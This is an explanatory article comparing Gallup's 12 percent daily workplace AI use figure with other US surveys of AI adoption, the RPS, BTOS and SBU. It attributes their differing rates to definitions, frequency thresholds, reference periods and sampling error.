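# Gallup's 12 percent daily AI use at work compared with other US surveys of AI adoption

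## The figures and what each one counts

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) at work usually publish an adoption rate, the share of a stated population of American workers or firms counted as using AI. Four of these surveys collected data in the last quarter of 2025, and their headline rates range from 12% to 78%.

The lowest figures come from Gallup, a polling company that asks employees how often they use AI in their role. *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, by Gallup's Kemp, reports that 12% use it daily and 26% use it at least a few times a week. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 46% were using it at least a few times a year in the same quarter. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Allen (2026), compares three other surveys, whose results seem hard to reconcile with Gallup's or with one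 another.

| Survey | Who runs it | Who answers | What it counts | Late-2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup workforce survey | Gallup | Employees aged 18 and over | Employees who use AI in their role daily / at least a few times a week / at least a few times a year | 12% / 26% / 46% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) | Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
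| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | US Census Bureau | Businesses with employees | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Senior executives | Workers employed at firms that use AI, whether or not they use it themselves | 78% |

The RPS row covers generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The other three surveys cover AI more broadly.

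Timing explains little of the spread. Gallup ran its survey from October 30 to November 13, the RPS and SBU readings are from November, and Allen's BTOS figure averages the last four biweekly readings of the year. AI use was rising, but too slowly for a few weeks to matter much. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) shows the RPS figure rising from 37.4% in the third quarter to 40.7% in the fourth, or about one point a month.

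The better explanation is that most of these figures measure different things. The 12% and 78% figures can both be right, because the first is the share of workers who use AI every day and the second is the share whose employer uses it somewhere in the business. Allen thinks the biggest source of variation is probably what each survey counts and whom it samples, and that question framing and respondents' knowledge and motives may also contribute. This is an informed judgement, and Allen does not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains. A survey may also be inaccurate even for the specific thing it measures.

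### An older puzzle

Surveys already disagreed this widely before the 2025 readings. In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed 16 existing surveys for the Federal Reserve Board in February 2025. Estimates of work-related adoption as of mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to about 40%. Estimates from surveys of firms spanned that whole range, while those from surveys of workers fell between 20% and 40%. Crane and colleagues concluded that measurement explained part of the disagreement about levels, but they put more weight on the rapid growth suggested by every series with repeated readings.

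A year later, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) noted that recent estimates still differed by more than a factor of ten. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the paper's lowest US example, 3% of firms, comes from a 2019 survey, three years before ChatGPT. But the paper also cites a BTOS estimate of 5% of businesses for February 2024 and a McKinsey estimate of 88% of organizations for 2025, and adoption could not plausibly have grown that much in between.

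Worker surveys found that 35% to 40% of workers used AI, while the main survey of firms, the Census Bureau's BTOS, found that only 5% to 7% of businesses did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the gap mostly to measurement. Its strongest evidence is that the BTOS rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. Several early papers had taken the low firm figure as evidence that companies were slow to adopt AI, in which case workers may have been using it without their employers' knowledge. The three economists who run the RPS co-wrote the St. Louis Fed paper, so they are partly explaining why their own worker survey disagrees with the government's firm survey, but the jump is in the Census Bureau's data.

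### The parts of an adoption figure

The surveys calculate their adoption rates over different populations, which is easy to overlook. Gallup surveys employees aged 18 and over, whereas the RPS excludes anyone over 64. The news outlet KSL's story on the Gallup poll features Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot associate in Florida who uses an AI assistant on his phone roughly every hour of his shift. Gallup could sample him and count him as a daily user, but he is too old for the RPS.

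Allen cites a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which 33% of workers who already used generative AI did so daily in December 2025, but Gallup's 12% is a share of all employees. Dividing the 12% by the 46% of employees Gallup counts as total users gives about 26%, a much fairer comparison, though still a rough one because the two surveys define users differently.

The surveys also differ in what they count. Gallup and the RPS count people, while the BTOS counts firms, each once regardless of size. The SBU also asks about firms but weights each by its number of employees. What a survey counts also determines what "use" can mean. A person uses AI by doing something with it, but a firm can count as a user because one department uses AI or because an AI program runs in the background without anyone thinking about it. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives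 the example of two businesses, one that needs AI to make what it sells and one that has only automated its customer service. Both arguably use AI, "but clearly not in the same way", and both would answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

The definition of AI can move a rate a long way on its own, and the SBU offers an unusually clean demonstration. Its executives saw a list of seven categories:

- autonomous vehicles
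- robotics
- data processing using machine learning (software that learns patterns from data)
- image processing using machine learning
- text generation using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT
- visual content creation
- other

The figure is 78% when it counts firms that use any of these AI technologies, and 54% when it counts only those that use text generation. Both figures use the same executives, month and weighting, so the 24-point gap comes entirely from the definition of AI use.

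The reference period is the stretch of time a question covers. The BTOS question on current use covers the past two weeks, so a firm that last used AI in the summer should answer no. In BTOS results from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses reported current use, and between 20% and 23% expected to use AI within the next six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The RPS's main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", has no stated period, so someone who tried a chatbot twice in the spring has to decide whether that counts as use.

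The frequency threshold, which is easy to confuse with the reference period, is how often someone must use AI to be counted. Gallup's three figures come from one survey and differ only in this threshold. The 12% who use AI daily are part of the 26% Gallup calls frequent users, who are in turn part of the 46% it calls total users, so adding the figures would count daily users three times. Subtracting them gives 14% who use AI a few times a week but not daily, and another 20% who use it less often than that but at least a few times a year.

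Finally, the surveys differ in sampling and weighting. Gallup surveys a panel it recruits by random sampling. The BTOS surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, and about 20,000 responded in each of the last four rounds of 2025. The SBU had 1,032 responses to its AI questions, from executives whom the Atlanta Fed recruits by telephone and whose identities its staff check. Respondents never match the population exactly, so survey organizations usually give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. The SBU's employment weights instead turn a figure about firms into one about the workers at those firms.

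### One workplace, many rates

In an invented bakery with a staff of ten, the owner uses a chatbot to draft emails every working day. The shop manager uses one about three times a week for social media posts, and a counter clerk uses one about once a week, most recently yesterday, to write window notices. Two bakers have used a chatbot three or four times this year to convert recipes, most recently in July. The bookkeeper has never opened a chatbot but uses accounting software every day that sorts invoices by machine learning. The other four use neither kind of software.

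| What the survey counts | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI daily | 10% |
| Workers who use any AI daily, invoice software included | 20% |
| Workers who use generative AI at least a few times a week | 20% |
| Workers who used generative AI in the last week | 30% |
| Workers who use generative AI at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Workers who use any AI at least a few times a year | 60% |
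| Workers whose firm used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 100% |
| Workers whose firm used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | 0% |

The bakery's use of AI is the same in every row. The last two rows are the most extreme because each firm is counted as a single yes or no, and writing emails and window notices is a business function but not part of making bread.

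Some of the rates also depend on the staff's own judgement. The bookkeeper counts in the "any AI" rows only if she thinks of her accounting software as AI, or if the question prompts her to. If a survey asked the whole bakery the RPS question, the three regular chatbot users would presumably say yes and the two bakers might answer yes or no, so the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

If the street also has four neighboring shops with one employee each and no AI, one firm in five uses AI (20%). But ten of the street's 14 workers (71%) have an employer that uses it, and five (36%) use generative AI themselves at least a few times a year. These rates fall in the same order as the BTOS, SBU and RPS figures and are not far from them. The example is invented, so it shows only that a spread like the real one can arise even when every respondent answers truthfully.

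### Sampling error

Two surveys that asked the same questions of the same population would still rarely agree to the decimal, because each reaches only some of the people it describes, and a different random sample would give a slightly different share. This variation is called sampling error, and the margin of error describes its usual size. A margin of plus or minus 1 point at 95% confidence means that if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 1 point of the true share, provided sampling were the only source of error.

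For a simple random sample the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

Gallup's late-2025 survey had 22,368 respondents, for which the textbook formula gives a margin of error of at most about 0.7 points, while Gallup states plus or minus 1. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 adults that September, for which the formula gives about 1.0, while Pew states 1.4. Published margins tend to be wider than textbook ones because weighting counts some answers more than others, which reduces the effective sample size. Pew's margin of 1.4 points is about what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 4,900 people.

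Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Pew had 5,133 employed respondents, and if weighting reduces precision as much among them, a figure for workers alone has a margin closer to 1.8 points. Goldschlag puts the standard errors of BTOS rates for individual industries at about 1 to 3 points. The formula above multiplies the standard error by 1.96, so the margins are about 2 to 6 points. A 3-point gap between two industries may therefore be only sampling error.

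The difference between two survey results is less certain than either result alone, because both could be off. If each has a margin of error of 1 point and the samples are independent, the difference has a margin of about 1.4 points. By that rough standard, the rise in Gallup's daily rate from 10% to 12% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025 is probably real. The further rise to 13% in early 2026 is less certain by itself.

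Sampling error is far too small to explain the gaps in the first table. If the surveys were simple random samples, the margin of error would be about half a point for the BTOS rate and 2.5 points for the SBU rate. The SBU's true margin must be wider because a few large firms account for much of the survey's weight, but the two rates are 60 points apart.

The margin of error also excludes errors that don't come from sampling. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce error or bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. If a question leads the bakery's bookkeeper to leave out her accounting software, asking a million bookkeepers will produce the same undercount with a very small margin of error.

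## How Gallup arrives at 12 percent

Gallup's 12% comes from a single question on a web form: "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role". *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026), by Makridis, whose affiliations include Gallup, reproduces the wording and uses the individual survey responses. Before the question, respondents see a one-sentence definition of AI as a computer that "does or enhances a task" a person would normally perform. They then pick one of seven answers. The top one is "daily", followed by three that begin with "a few times" (per week, per month or per year). Below those come "once a year", an option for even rarer use, and "never".

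The scale has no exact answer for someone who uses AI once a week, like the counter clerk in the invented bakery. The closest is probably "a few times a month." The question also doesn't define "daily," so a part-time nurse who uses AI on each of her three weekly shifts could reasonably choose either of the top two answers. Nor does it set a reference period, so a worker who started using a chatbot in October and now opens it every morning can already answer "daily."

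The 22,368 people who filled in the fall 2025 survey worked full or part time for US organizations. Gallup weighted their responses to match national figures for gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.

Gallup's daily users gave the first answer, its frequent users either of the first two, and its total users any of the first four. Split into bands that don't overlap, the fall responses look like this:

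| Answer | Share of employees, fall 2025 | Gallup's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | Daily, frequent and total |
| A few times a week | 14% | Frequent and total |
| A few times a month or a few times a year | 20% | Total only |
| Once a year or less often, but not never | About 5% | None |
| Never | 49% | None |

The 14% and 20% are differences between rounded figures, so each could be off by up to a point.

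### The 5 percent who are neither users nor "never"

Gallup's figures of 46% for total users and 49% for people who never use AI add up to 95%. Rounding can explain only about one of the missing five points. The rest must be mostly people who chose "once a year" or "less often than once a year", which is too infrequent for Gallup to count them as users. It may also include a few people who skipped the question, if Gallup keeps them in the base.

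Makridis groups these rare users with people who never use AI, which is consistent with Gallup's cutoff. This is sensible, because someone who tried a chatbot once last spring hardly "uses AI at work" in the ordinary sense. But it affects the headlines. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reported, based on Gallup's February 2026 survey, that half of Americans now used AI at work, a first for Gallup's surveys. If Gallup had counted everyone who didn't answer "never", the figure would already have been about 51% the previous fall.

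Press reports rounded the fall figures further. Fortune (2026) and KSL ran the same wire story, which described the 26% of workers who used AI frequently as "roughly one-quarter" and the 46% who used it at least a few times a year as "nearly half". Kemp also uses "nearly half", but for the 49% who never use AI. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers who see only one of them could form quite different impressions.

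The published figures also depend slightly on how an analyst processes the responses. Using Gallup's data for workers aged 20 to 65, Makridis finds that 25.0% use AI frequently and 18.8% occasionally, for a total of 43.8% compared with Gallup's published 46%. This 2-point difference is larger than Gallup's stated margin of error. The age limits alone are unlikely to explain it, because the few workers they exclude would have to be unusually heavy users of AI. Differences in weighting or in the treatment of missing answers seem more likely.

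### Is the rise from 10% to 12% more than sampling error?

Daily use was 10% in August 2025 and 12% in the fall. Gallup reports a margin of error of 1 point for both surveys, which applies to shares near 50%. The margin is smaller for shares of 10% or 12%, so calculating it directly gives a more precise test of whether daily use rose.

The calculation needs the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses compared with a simple random sample of the same size, mostly because of weighting. Kemp (2026), in *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces?*, gives a design effect of 2.46 for the August survey and 2.26 for the fall one. Dividing each sample by its design effect gives the effective sample size:

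- August: 23,068 / 2.46 ≈ 9,377
- Fall: 22,368 / 2.26 ≈ 9,897

So the fall survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 9,900 people. If the two samples are independent, the margin of error for the change in daily use is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 9,377 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 9,897) ≈ 0.9 points

A rise of 2 points is well above the margin. The actual rise could be as small as 1 point because of rounding, since 10% could be 10.5% and 12% could be 11.5%, but even that slightly exceeds the margin.

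The samples aren't independent. Among the workers Makridis studies, 62.6% answered the AI question in at least two rounds. When the same people answer twice, some of the luck in who was sampled cancels out of the comparison, so the true margin is probably somewhat smaller than 0.9.

The margin of error could also be larger, because Gallup may not have asked everyone in the sample the AI question. Makridis mentions roughly 10,000 respondents to the AI questions per quarter, although his overall count of 78,939 responses across six rounds works out to about 13,000 per round. With 10,000 in each survey and the same design effects, the margin for the change grows to about 1.3 points. The reported 2-point rise would still exceed that margin, but rounding could hide a rise of only about 1 point, which would not.

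The same arithmetic on the full samples gives a margin of about 1.2 points for the change in frequent use, which rose from 23% to 26%, clearly more than the margin. Total use rose from 45% to 46%, which is within its margin of about 1.4 points. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* reported that all three measures were up from the previous quarter, but Kemp's description of total use as flat is safer because the change is smaller than the margin.

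### The series since 2023

Gallup asked the question once a year in 2023 and 2024 and has asked it every quarter since the second quarter of 2025.

| Survey | Daily | Frequent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | – | 11% | 21% |
| Q2 2024 | 4% | About 12% | About 27% |
| Q2 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| Q4 2025 | 12% | 26% | 46% |
| Q1 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| Q2 2026 | 15% | 30% | 52% |
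| Q3 2026 (August) | 16% | 32% | 53% |

The 2023 figures and the 4% for 2024 come from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. The frequent share for 2024 is Makridis's 12.1% for workers aged 20 to 65. The 2024 total is calculated from the 13-point rise over the following year reported in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures for the second and third quarters of 2025, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* gives those for the second quarter of 2026.

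Together, these results are better evidence of growth than any single comparison. Because of rounding alone, the reported increase from 12% to 13% in early 2026 could reflect anything from no change to a 2-point rise. But daily use has risen in every reading since 2024, and the 4-point rise from the fall of 2025 to August 2026 is far too large to be sampling error.

Total use stopped growing in the fall quarter, and KSL's story on the results mentioned signs that adoption might be starting to plateau after its rapid growth between 2024 and 2025. Total use then rose 7 points over the next three quarters.

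Growth has also shifted from occasional to frequent use. Between 2023 and mid-2025, total use rose by 19 points and frequent use by only 8, so most of the new users were occasional ones. From mid-2025 to August 2026, both rose by 13 points, and the share who use AI a few times a month or a few times a year was 21% at the start and end of that period. Daily users were about a fifth of all users in mid-2025 and are now about 30%.

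The occasional group stays about the same size because people join it as others leave. Makridis follows individuals from one survey to the next and finds that only 54.6% of occasional users were still in that group the next time. Another 27.9% had become frequent users, and 17.5% had dropped to once a year or less. Of the people who started in that lowest band, 16.2% had moved up to occasional use.

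Frequent use is more persistent, with 77.3% of frequent users still in that group at the next survey. Some of the movement is presumably noise, because a person who uses a chatbot about once a week has to round up or down when answering and may not round the same way every quarter.

### Where the daily users are

The national 12% is an average over very different kinds of work. These are the fall 2025 rates for some of the groups Gallup reports:

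| Group | Daily | Frequent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 12% | 26% | 46% |
| Technology | 31% | 57% | 77% |
| Professional services | 16% | 36% | 62% |
| Healthcare | 13% | 25% | 41% |
| Retail | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| Remote-capable jobs | 19% | 40% | 66% |
| Jobs that are not remote-capable | 7% | 17% | 32% |

Total use was 64% in finance and 63% in higher education, close to the level in professional services, and 56% in K-12 education. Manufacturing, government and social services were in the low 40 percent range, like healthcare.

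Technology leads on every measure, but the gaps between the other industries depend a lot on how often workers must use AI to be counted. Professional services were 21 points ahead of healthcare in total use but only 3 points ahead in daily use. About 32% of the healthcare workers who used AI at all used it daily, compared with about 26% in professional services. In retail, which had the lowest total use of any industry, the share was 30%.

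One possible reason is that healthcare and retail workers often use AI for tasks they repeat every shift, while office workers may use it only for an occasional document. This is a guess, and the difference itself may be due to sampling error. If an industry had 1,000 respondents and the same design effect as the whole survey, a daily rate of around 12% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

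The remote-capable split is more reliable because both groups are large. Remote-capable jobs are those a person could reasonably do from home, whether or not they do, so most are desk jobs. Daily use was 19% in these jobs and 7% in others. The ratio between the two groups rises with frequency of use, from about 2 to 1 for total use to nearly 3 to 1 for daily use.

These rates allow a rough check on the 12% figure. For 19% and 7% to average 12%, about 42% of employees must be in remote-capable jobs. The rates for frequent and total use imply 39% and 41%, so the figures are consistent. Employees in remote-capable jobs, roughly two-fifths of the total, therefore make up about two-thirds of daily users.

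The split also gives some idea of how much the mix of jobs in the sample affects the daily rate. Gallup's weighting targets do not include occupation or industry. Weighting by education probably corrects much of any imbalance, since people with desk jobs tend to have degrees, but it can't correct all of it. If the weighted sample had 5 points too many people in remote-capable jobs, the daily rate would be too high by about 0.6 points (5% of the 12-point gap between those jobs and the rest). That is about as large as the sampling margin on the daily rate, but much too small to explain the difference between Gallup and the other surveys.

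Daily use has since grown fastest in industries where it was already high. By August 2026, Gallup found that it had reached 44% in technology, up 13 points in less than a year, and 24% in professional services, up 8 points. It was 29% in finance and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

### What "daily" leaves out

Gallup's question measures how many days a person uses AI, though people often read the answer as a measure of how much they use it. An office manager who has a chatbot reword one email every morning and a programmer who works with a coding assistant for six hours a day both count as daily users. An analyst who spends all of Monday and Tuesday running documents through a language model falls in the "few times a week" band, though she may well use AI for more hours than most daily users. The 12% therefore can't be converted into a share of working time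 or an estimate of how much work AI is doing.

The same caution applies to "frequent". The Common Sense describes the 28% who were frequent users in early 2026 as people who use AI weekly, but those who use it exactly once a week probably answered "a few times a month" and so aren't counted in that figure.

The frequency question also doesn't cover which tools employees use, so Gallup asks about those separately. In the second quarter of 2025, according to Kemp, more than six in ten employees who used AI at work used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% used writing and editing tools, and 14% used coding assistants. Frequent users were more likely than less frequent users to use coding assistants (22% against 8%) and tools for data science or analytics (18% against 8%). Frequency is therefore somewhat related to the kind of use, although most frequent users did not use coding assistants.

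By the second quarter of 2026, the most common tasks among employees who used AI were writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%). Coding assistance and automation were at 16% each. AI users were 52% of employees, so about 8% of all employees were using AI to help with code.

Gallup's 12% includes everyone who uses AI daily, whether for one task or seven, but the number of tasks may matter as much as the number of days. Kemp found that 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes thought it had improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. He points out that this doesn't show that adding tasks causes the gains, since people who find AI useful will look for more things to do with it.

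## Daily, weekly or a few times a year: the frequency threshold

The RPS also measures how often workers use AI, so it can be compared with Gallup at three thresholds instead of one. The RPS figures below come from Allen's note, and the Gallup figures from the fall survey, which ended in the same month.

| Threshold | Gallup, fall 2025 | RPS, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% (answered "daily") | 12% (every day last week) |
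| Weekly, loosely speaking | 26% (a few times a week or more) | 35.2% (at least once last week) |
| Any use | 46% (a few times a year or more) | 40.7% (use generative AI for their job) |

The daily rates are identical, but the RPS is 9 points higher in the second row and 5 points lower in the third. This change of direction suggests that the thresholds differ more than their names do, because if the RPS had simply reached people who are keener on AI, it would be higher in all three rows.

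### Regrouping the RPS answers

A worker who used a chatbot on only one day last week counts toward the RPS's 35.2%. If that was typical, Gallup probably wouldn't count her as a frequent user, since the closest answer on its scale is "a few times a month".

Estimating how many workers are in her position takes a finer breakdown of the RPS answers. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, provide one for November 2024:

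| RPS answer, November 2024 | Share of workers | Closest Gallup answer |
|---|---|---|
| Used it every day last week | 9.1% | Daily |
| Used it on several days last week | 9.6% | A few times a week |
| Used it on one day last week | 7.7% | A few times a month |
| Use it, but not last week | 4.6% | A few times a month or a few times a year |
| All users | 31.0% | |

The RPS weekly figure of 26.4% is the sum of the first three bands (9.1%, 9.6% and 7.7%). Gallup's frequent group corresponds to the first two, which total 18.7%. Raising the threshold from one day a week to several therefore removes 7.7 points, or 29% of the people the RPS counts as having used AI that week.

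Allen's figures for November 2025 don't separate workers who used generative AI on one day from those who used it on several, but they allow an estimate. Since 35.2% of workers used it at least once and 12% used it every day, 23.2% used it on some days only. A year earlier, about 55% of that middle group had used it on several days. If the split was the same in 2025, 12.9% of workers were several-day users. Adding the 12% who were daily users gives an RPS equivalent of Gallup's frequent group of 24.9%, compared with Gallup's own figure of 26%.

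The split may have shifted, but if several-day users made up half to two-thirds of the middle group, the result would be between 23.6% and 27.5%. The threshold can therefore account for essentially all of the 9-point gap.

The same regrouping works less well at other dates. Gallup ran no survey in late 2024, but interpolating linearly between its frequent-use rates for mid-2024 (about 12%) and mid-2025 (19%) gives roughly 15% for November 2024. The regrouped RPS figure of 18.7% is 3 or 4 points higher. For the second quarter of 2026, The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives an RPS last-week rate of 39.2%. Reducing that by 29% again gives about 28%, which is 2 points below Gallup's 30%. Regrouping removes most of the gap each time, but the near-exact match in November 2025 is partly due to the choice of month.

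### Why Gallup's total is higher

At the lowest threshold, Gallup's figure is 5 points higher than the RPS figure. Most of this difference is among occasional users. In Gallup's survey, 20% of employees use AI a few times a month or a few times a year. The matching RPS group is AI users who used it on only one day in the survey week or not at all that week. It comes to about 16% if the 2024 split by frequency of use still held.

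Someone who used a chatbot in March and again in July can choose "a few times a year" on Gallup's survey and be counted as a user. On the RPS she can answer only yes or no, and many people in her position would say no, since they might not think of themselves as users after using it twice.

The RPS results suggest that few people who use AI only a few times a year say yes when asked whether they use it. Someone who uses AI on four days a year has about a 1 in 13 chance of having used it in any particular week, so for every such person among last week's users, there should be about 12 among the users who skipped that week. Only 5.5% of workers in November 2025 were users who had skipped the previous week, so at most about 6% of workers can both use AI this rarely and have said yes. The real share is probably well below that, because the 5.5% must also include people who use AI once or twice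 a month.

Gallup's broader definition of AI should also raise its total. The published results don't show how much of the 5 points comes from each cause.

### A usual week and last week

Gallup asks how often people use AI, whereas the RPS asks about their use in a particular week. The RPS follow-up question on personal use is "Did you use Generative AI outside your job LAST WEEK?" (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*). The question about use at work is presumably worded similarly.

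"Every day last week" is a stricter test than "daily". Someone with a five-day week who uses AI on 90% of her workdays would probably tell Gallup that she uses it daily. But if the days she doesn't use it fall at random, the chance that she used it on all five days last week is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so she would fall in the RPS's several-days band about two times in five. Few people who don't call themselves daily users would report using AI every day last week, since someone who uses it on 60% of workdays has only an 8% chance of a full week.

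Recall has the opposite effect at lower frequencies of use. Someone who uses AI on two days a month, in different weeks, has a nearly even chance of having used it last week. The one-day band therefore mixes weekly users with less frequent users who happened to have a task for it. The RPS estimate of how many workers use AI in a typical week can still be accurate, but the people it counts aren't all weekly users.

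A third survey gives some idea of the size of these effects. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They copied the RPS's yes-or-no question about using generative AI for work, then asked those who said yes how many days each week they use it. This follow-up asks about habit, as Gallup's question does, but workers answer with a number.

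| Share of workplace users | RPS, November 2024 (last week) | Hartley and colleagues (usual week) |
|---|---|---|
| Every day, or five days | 29% | About 33% |
| Several days | 31% | 35% on two or three days |
| One day | 25% | About 12% |
| No days | 15% | – |
| Any other answer | – | About 20% |

The last row covers people who answered four, six, seven or zero days. Even if all of them had answered zero, only 32% of users in this survey would have used AI on one day or none, compared with 40% in the RPS. People seem to report somewhat more AI use when asked about their usual week than when asked about their last week. The two surveys used different panels and mostly different dates, so the comparison is suggestive at best, though it fits the arithmetic above.

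Gallup's scale is ambiguous for people who use AI two days a week. In the Hartley survey, they make up about 17% of users, or around 6% of all workers. Gallup would count them as frequent users only if they think two is "a few".

The RPS leaves out people who had a job but were away from it all week, because they couldn't have used AI at work. Gallup has no such rule, and an employee on vacation can still answer "daily". In November 2024 the RPS left out 145 respondents for this reason, or about 4% of those employed. Counting them as non-users would lower its 12% by only about half a point.

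### From a share of users to a share of workers

The Hartley survey's 33% is a share of users, so it needs converting before it can be set beside the 12% from Gallup and the RPS:

share of workers who use AI daily = share of users who use it daily × adoption rate

Hartley and colleagues put adoption at the end of 2025 in the mid-to-high 30% range. An adoption rate of 36% gives 0.33 × 0.36 = 0.12, or 12% of workers. Rates from 35% to 39% give between 11.6% and 12.9%.

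This assumes that both numbers describe the same period. Allen dates the 33% to December 2025, but the July 2026 version of the paper gives no date for it and reports it alongside results from the first wave, a year earlier. If the 33% is instead an average over all six waves, it should be multiplied by the average adoption rate. That rate is 30% (about 7,500 of the 25,146 respondents), which puts daily users at 10% of workers. It is therefore fairer to report a range of 10% to 13% than a third exact match.

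Some workers who use AI every day they work also fall outside the 33%. A part-timer who works three shifts a week and uses a chatbot on each would answer "three". She would count as a daily user in the RPS, because *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* describes the top band as use on every workday.

Shares of users also depend on how many light users a survey counts. Gallup and the RPS both find that 12% of workers use AI daily, but these workers make up 29% of users in the RPS and 26% in Gallup, because Gallup's total includes more people who hardly use AI. A survey that counted everyone who had ever tried a chatbot at work would report an even lower share with the same number of daily users.

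The base matters for more recent figures too. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) describes daily use as low, at about a quarter of generative AI users. People who used generative AI at work or in their personal lives made up 62% of adults in May 2026, so about 15% or 16% of adults used it daily. That is very close to the 16% of employees who used AI daily in Gallup's August 2026 survey, but the two figures measure different things. The Stanford-based estimate includes people without jobs and people who use AI only outside work, while Gallup's figure covers only employees' use at work.

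### How much the match at 12% is worth

The two surveys' identical daily rates roughly confirm each other, but the exact match is partly luck.

Two known differences should make Gallup's daily rate higher than the RPS rate. Gallup counts any kind of AI, and its habit question is easier to satisfy than "every day last week". The Hartley comparison suggests that the easier question adds about 4% of users, or 1 to 2 percentage points as a share of workers. Since the two rates are equal, something else must offset these differences. An obvious candidate is the RPS's online panel, whose members signed up themselves and may use AI more than other workers.

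The history of the two series also counts against a stable agreement:

| Period | Gallup, daily | RPS, every day last week |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 4% | 12.1% (August) |
| November 2024 | No survey | 9.1% |
| Mid-2025 | 8% | – |
| November 2025 | 12% | 12% |

In mid-2024, the RPS rate was three times Gallup's. Gallup's rate then tripled in about a year and a half, while the RPS rate ended almost where it began. In April 2026, Allen compared the RPS's 12% from November with Gallup's 8% from mid-2025, which made the surveys look further apart than they were by then. The gap disappears when the readings come from the same month, but a comparison at almost any earlier date would have found one.

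Daily use in the RPS fell from 12.1% to 9.1% between August and November 2024, even though AI was spreading. A likely explanation is a change in the published answer bands. August had one band for people who had used AI on some days but not every day, while November had two, one for several days and one for a single day. In August, someone who used AI on four days out of five may have chosen "every day" because it seemed closer than the only alternative, "at least one day".

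Figures for use outside work support this reading. Between the same two surveys, the share of adults using generative AI outside their jobs rose from 36.0% to 39.3%, but the share doing so daily fell from 6.9% to 4.4%. People are unlikely to have given up daily use while overall adoption was growing. If the answer list was responsible, a small change to it moved the RPS daily rate by up to 3 points, and the match with Gallup in 2025 depends on which list the RPS used.

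The 2024 figures also reflect a later correction. The economists who run the RPS found that an opening question about whether people had heard of generative AI had lowered reported use, so they reweighted the 2024 answers to compensate. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reported that 23% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week and 9% on every workday. The published version reports 27% and 10%. Daily use changed much less than weekly use in percentage points, so the RPS would have been well above Gallup in 2024 even without the correction.

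Sampling error could also help explain why the two surveys match. Each RPS round includes about 3,700 employed people. If weighting reduces the RPS's precision as much as it reduces Gallup's, the margin of error on the RPS's 12% is about 1.6 points, and the margin on the difference between the surveys is about 1.7. These estimates treat the RPS as a random sample, which it isn't, so the real uncertainty is larger. Two surveys measuring true rates of 11% and 13% could easily both have reported 12%.

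In late 2025, roughly one worker in eight used AI at work every day. Three surveys with different panels put the share between 10% and 13%.

The surveys agree less about whether people who used AI were using it more often. In the RPS, daily users made up 29% of all users both in November 2024 and a year later, so daily use grew only because more people used AI. In Gallup's data, the share rose from about 15% in mid-2024 to 26% in the fall of 2025, so the typical user was also using AI more often. The difference in thresholds doesn't explain this disagreement, since each survey kept its own threshold throughout.

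### How long daily users spend with AI

The RPS also asks how long people use AI, so its November 2024 results show how many daily users are light users and how many are heavy. The table shows how long per day people actively used generative AI for work, by how often they had used it in the previous week.

| Use last week | Under 15 minutes | 15 to 59 minutes | 1 hour to under 4 | 4 hours or more |
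|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 7.5% | 26.9% | 42.8% | 22.9% |
| Several days | 15.8% | 53.6% | 28.8% | About 2% |
| One day | 31.8% | 47.1% | 19.7% | About 1% |

Daily use is a reasonable, if crude, sign of heavy use. Only 7.5% of daily users spent less than 15 minutes a day with AI, while about two-thirds spent an hour or more. Daily users were also far more likely than less frequent users to spend half the working day with it.

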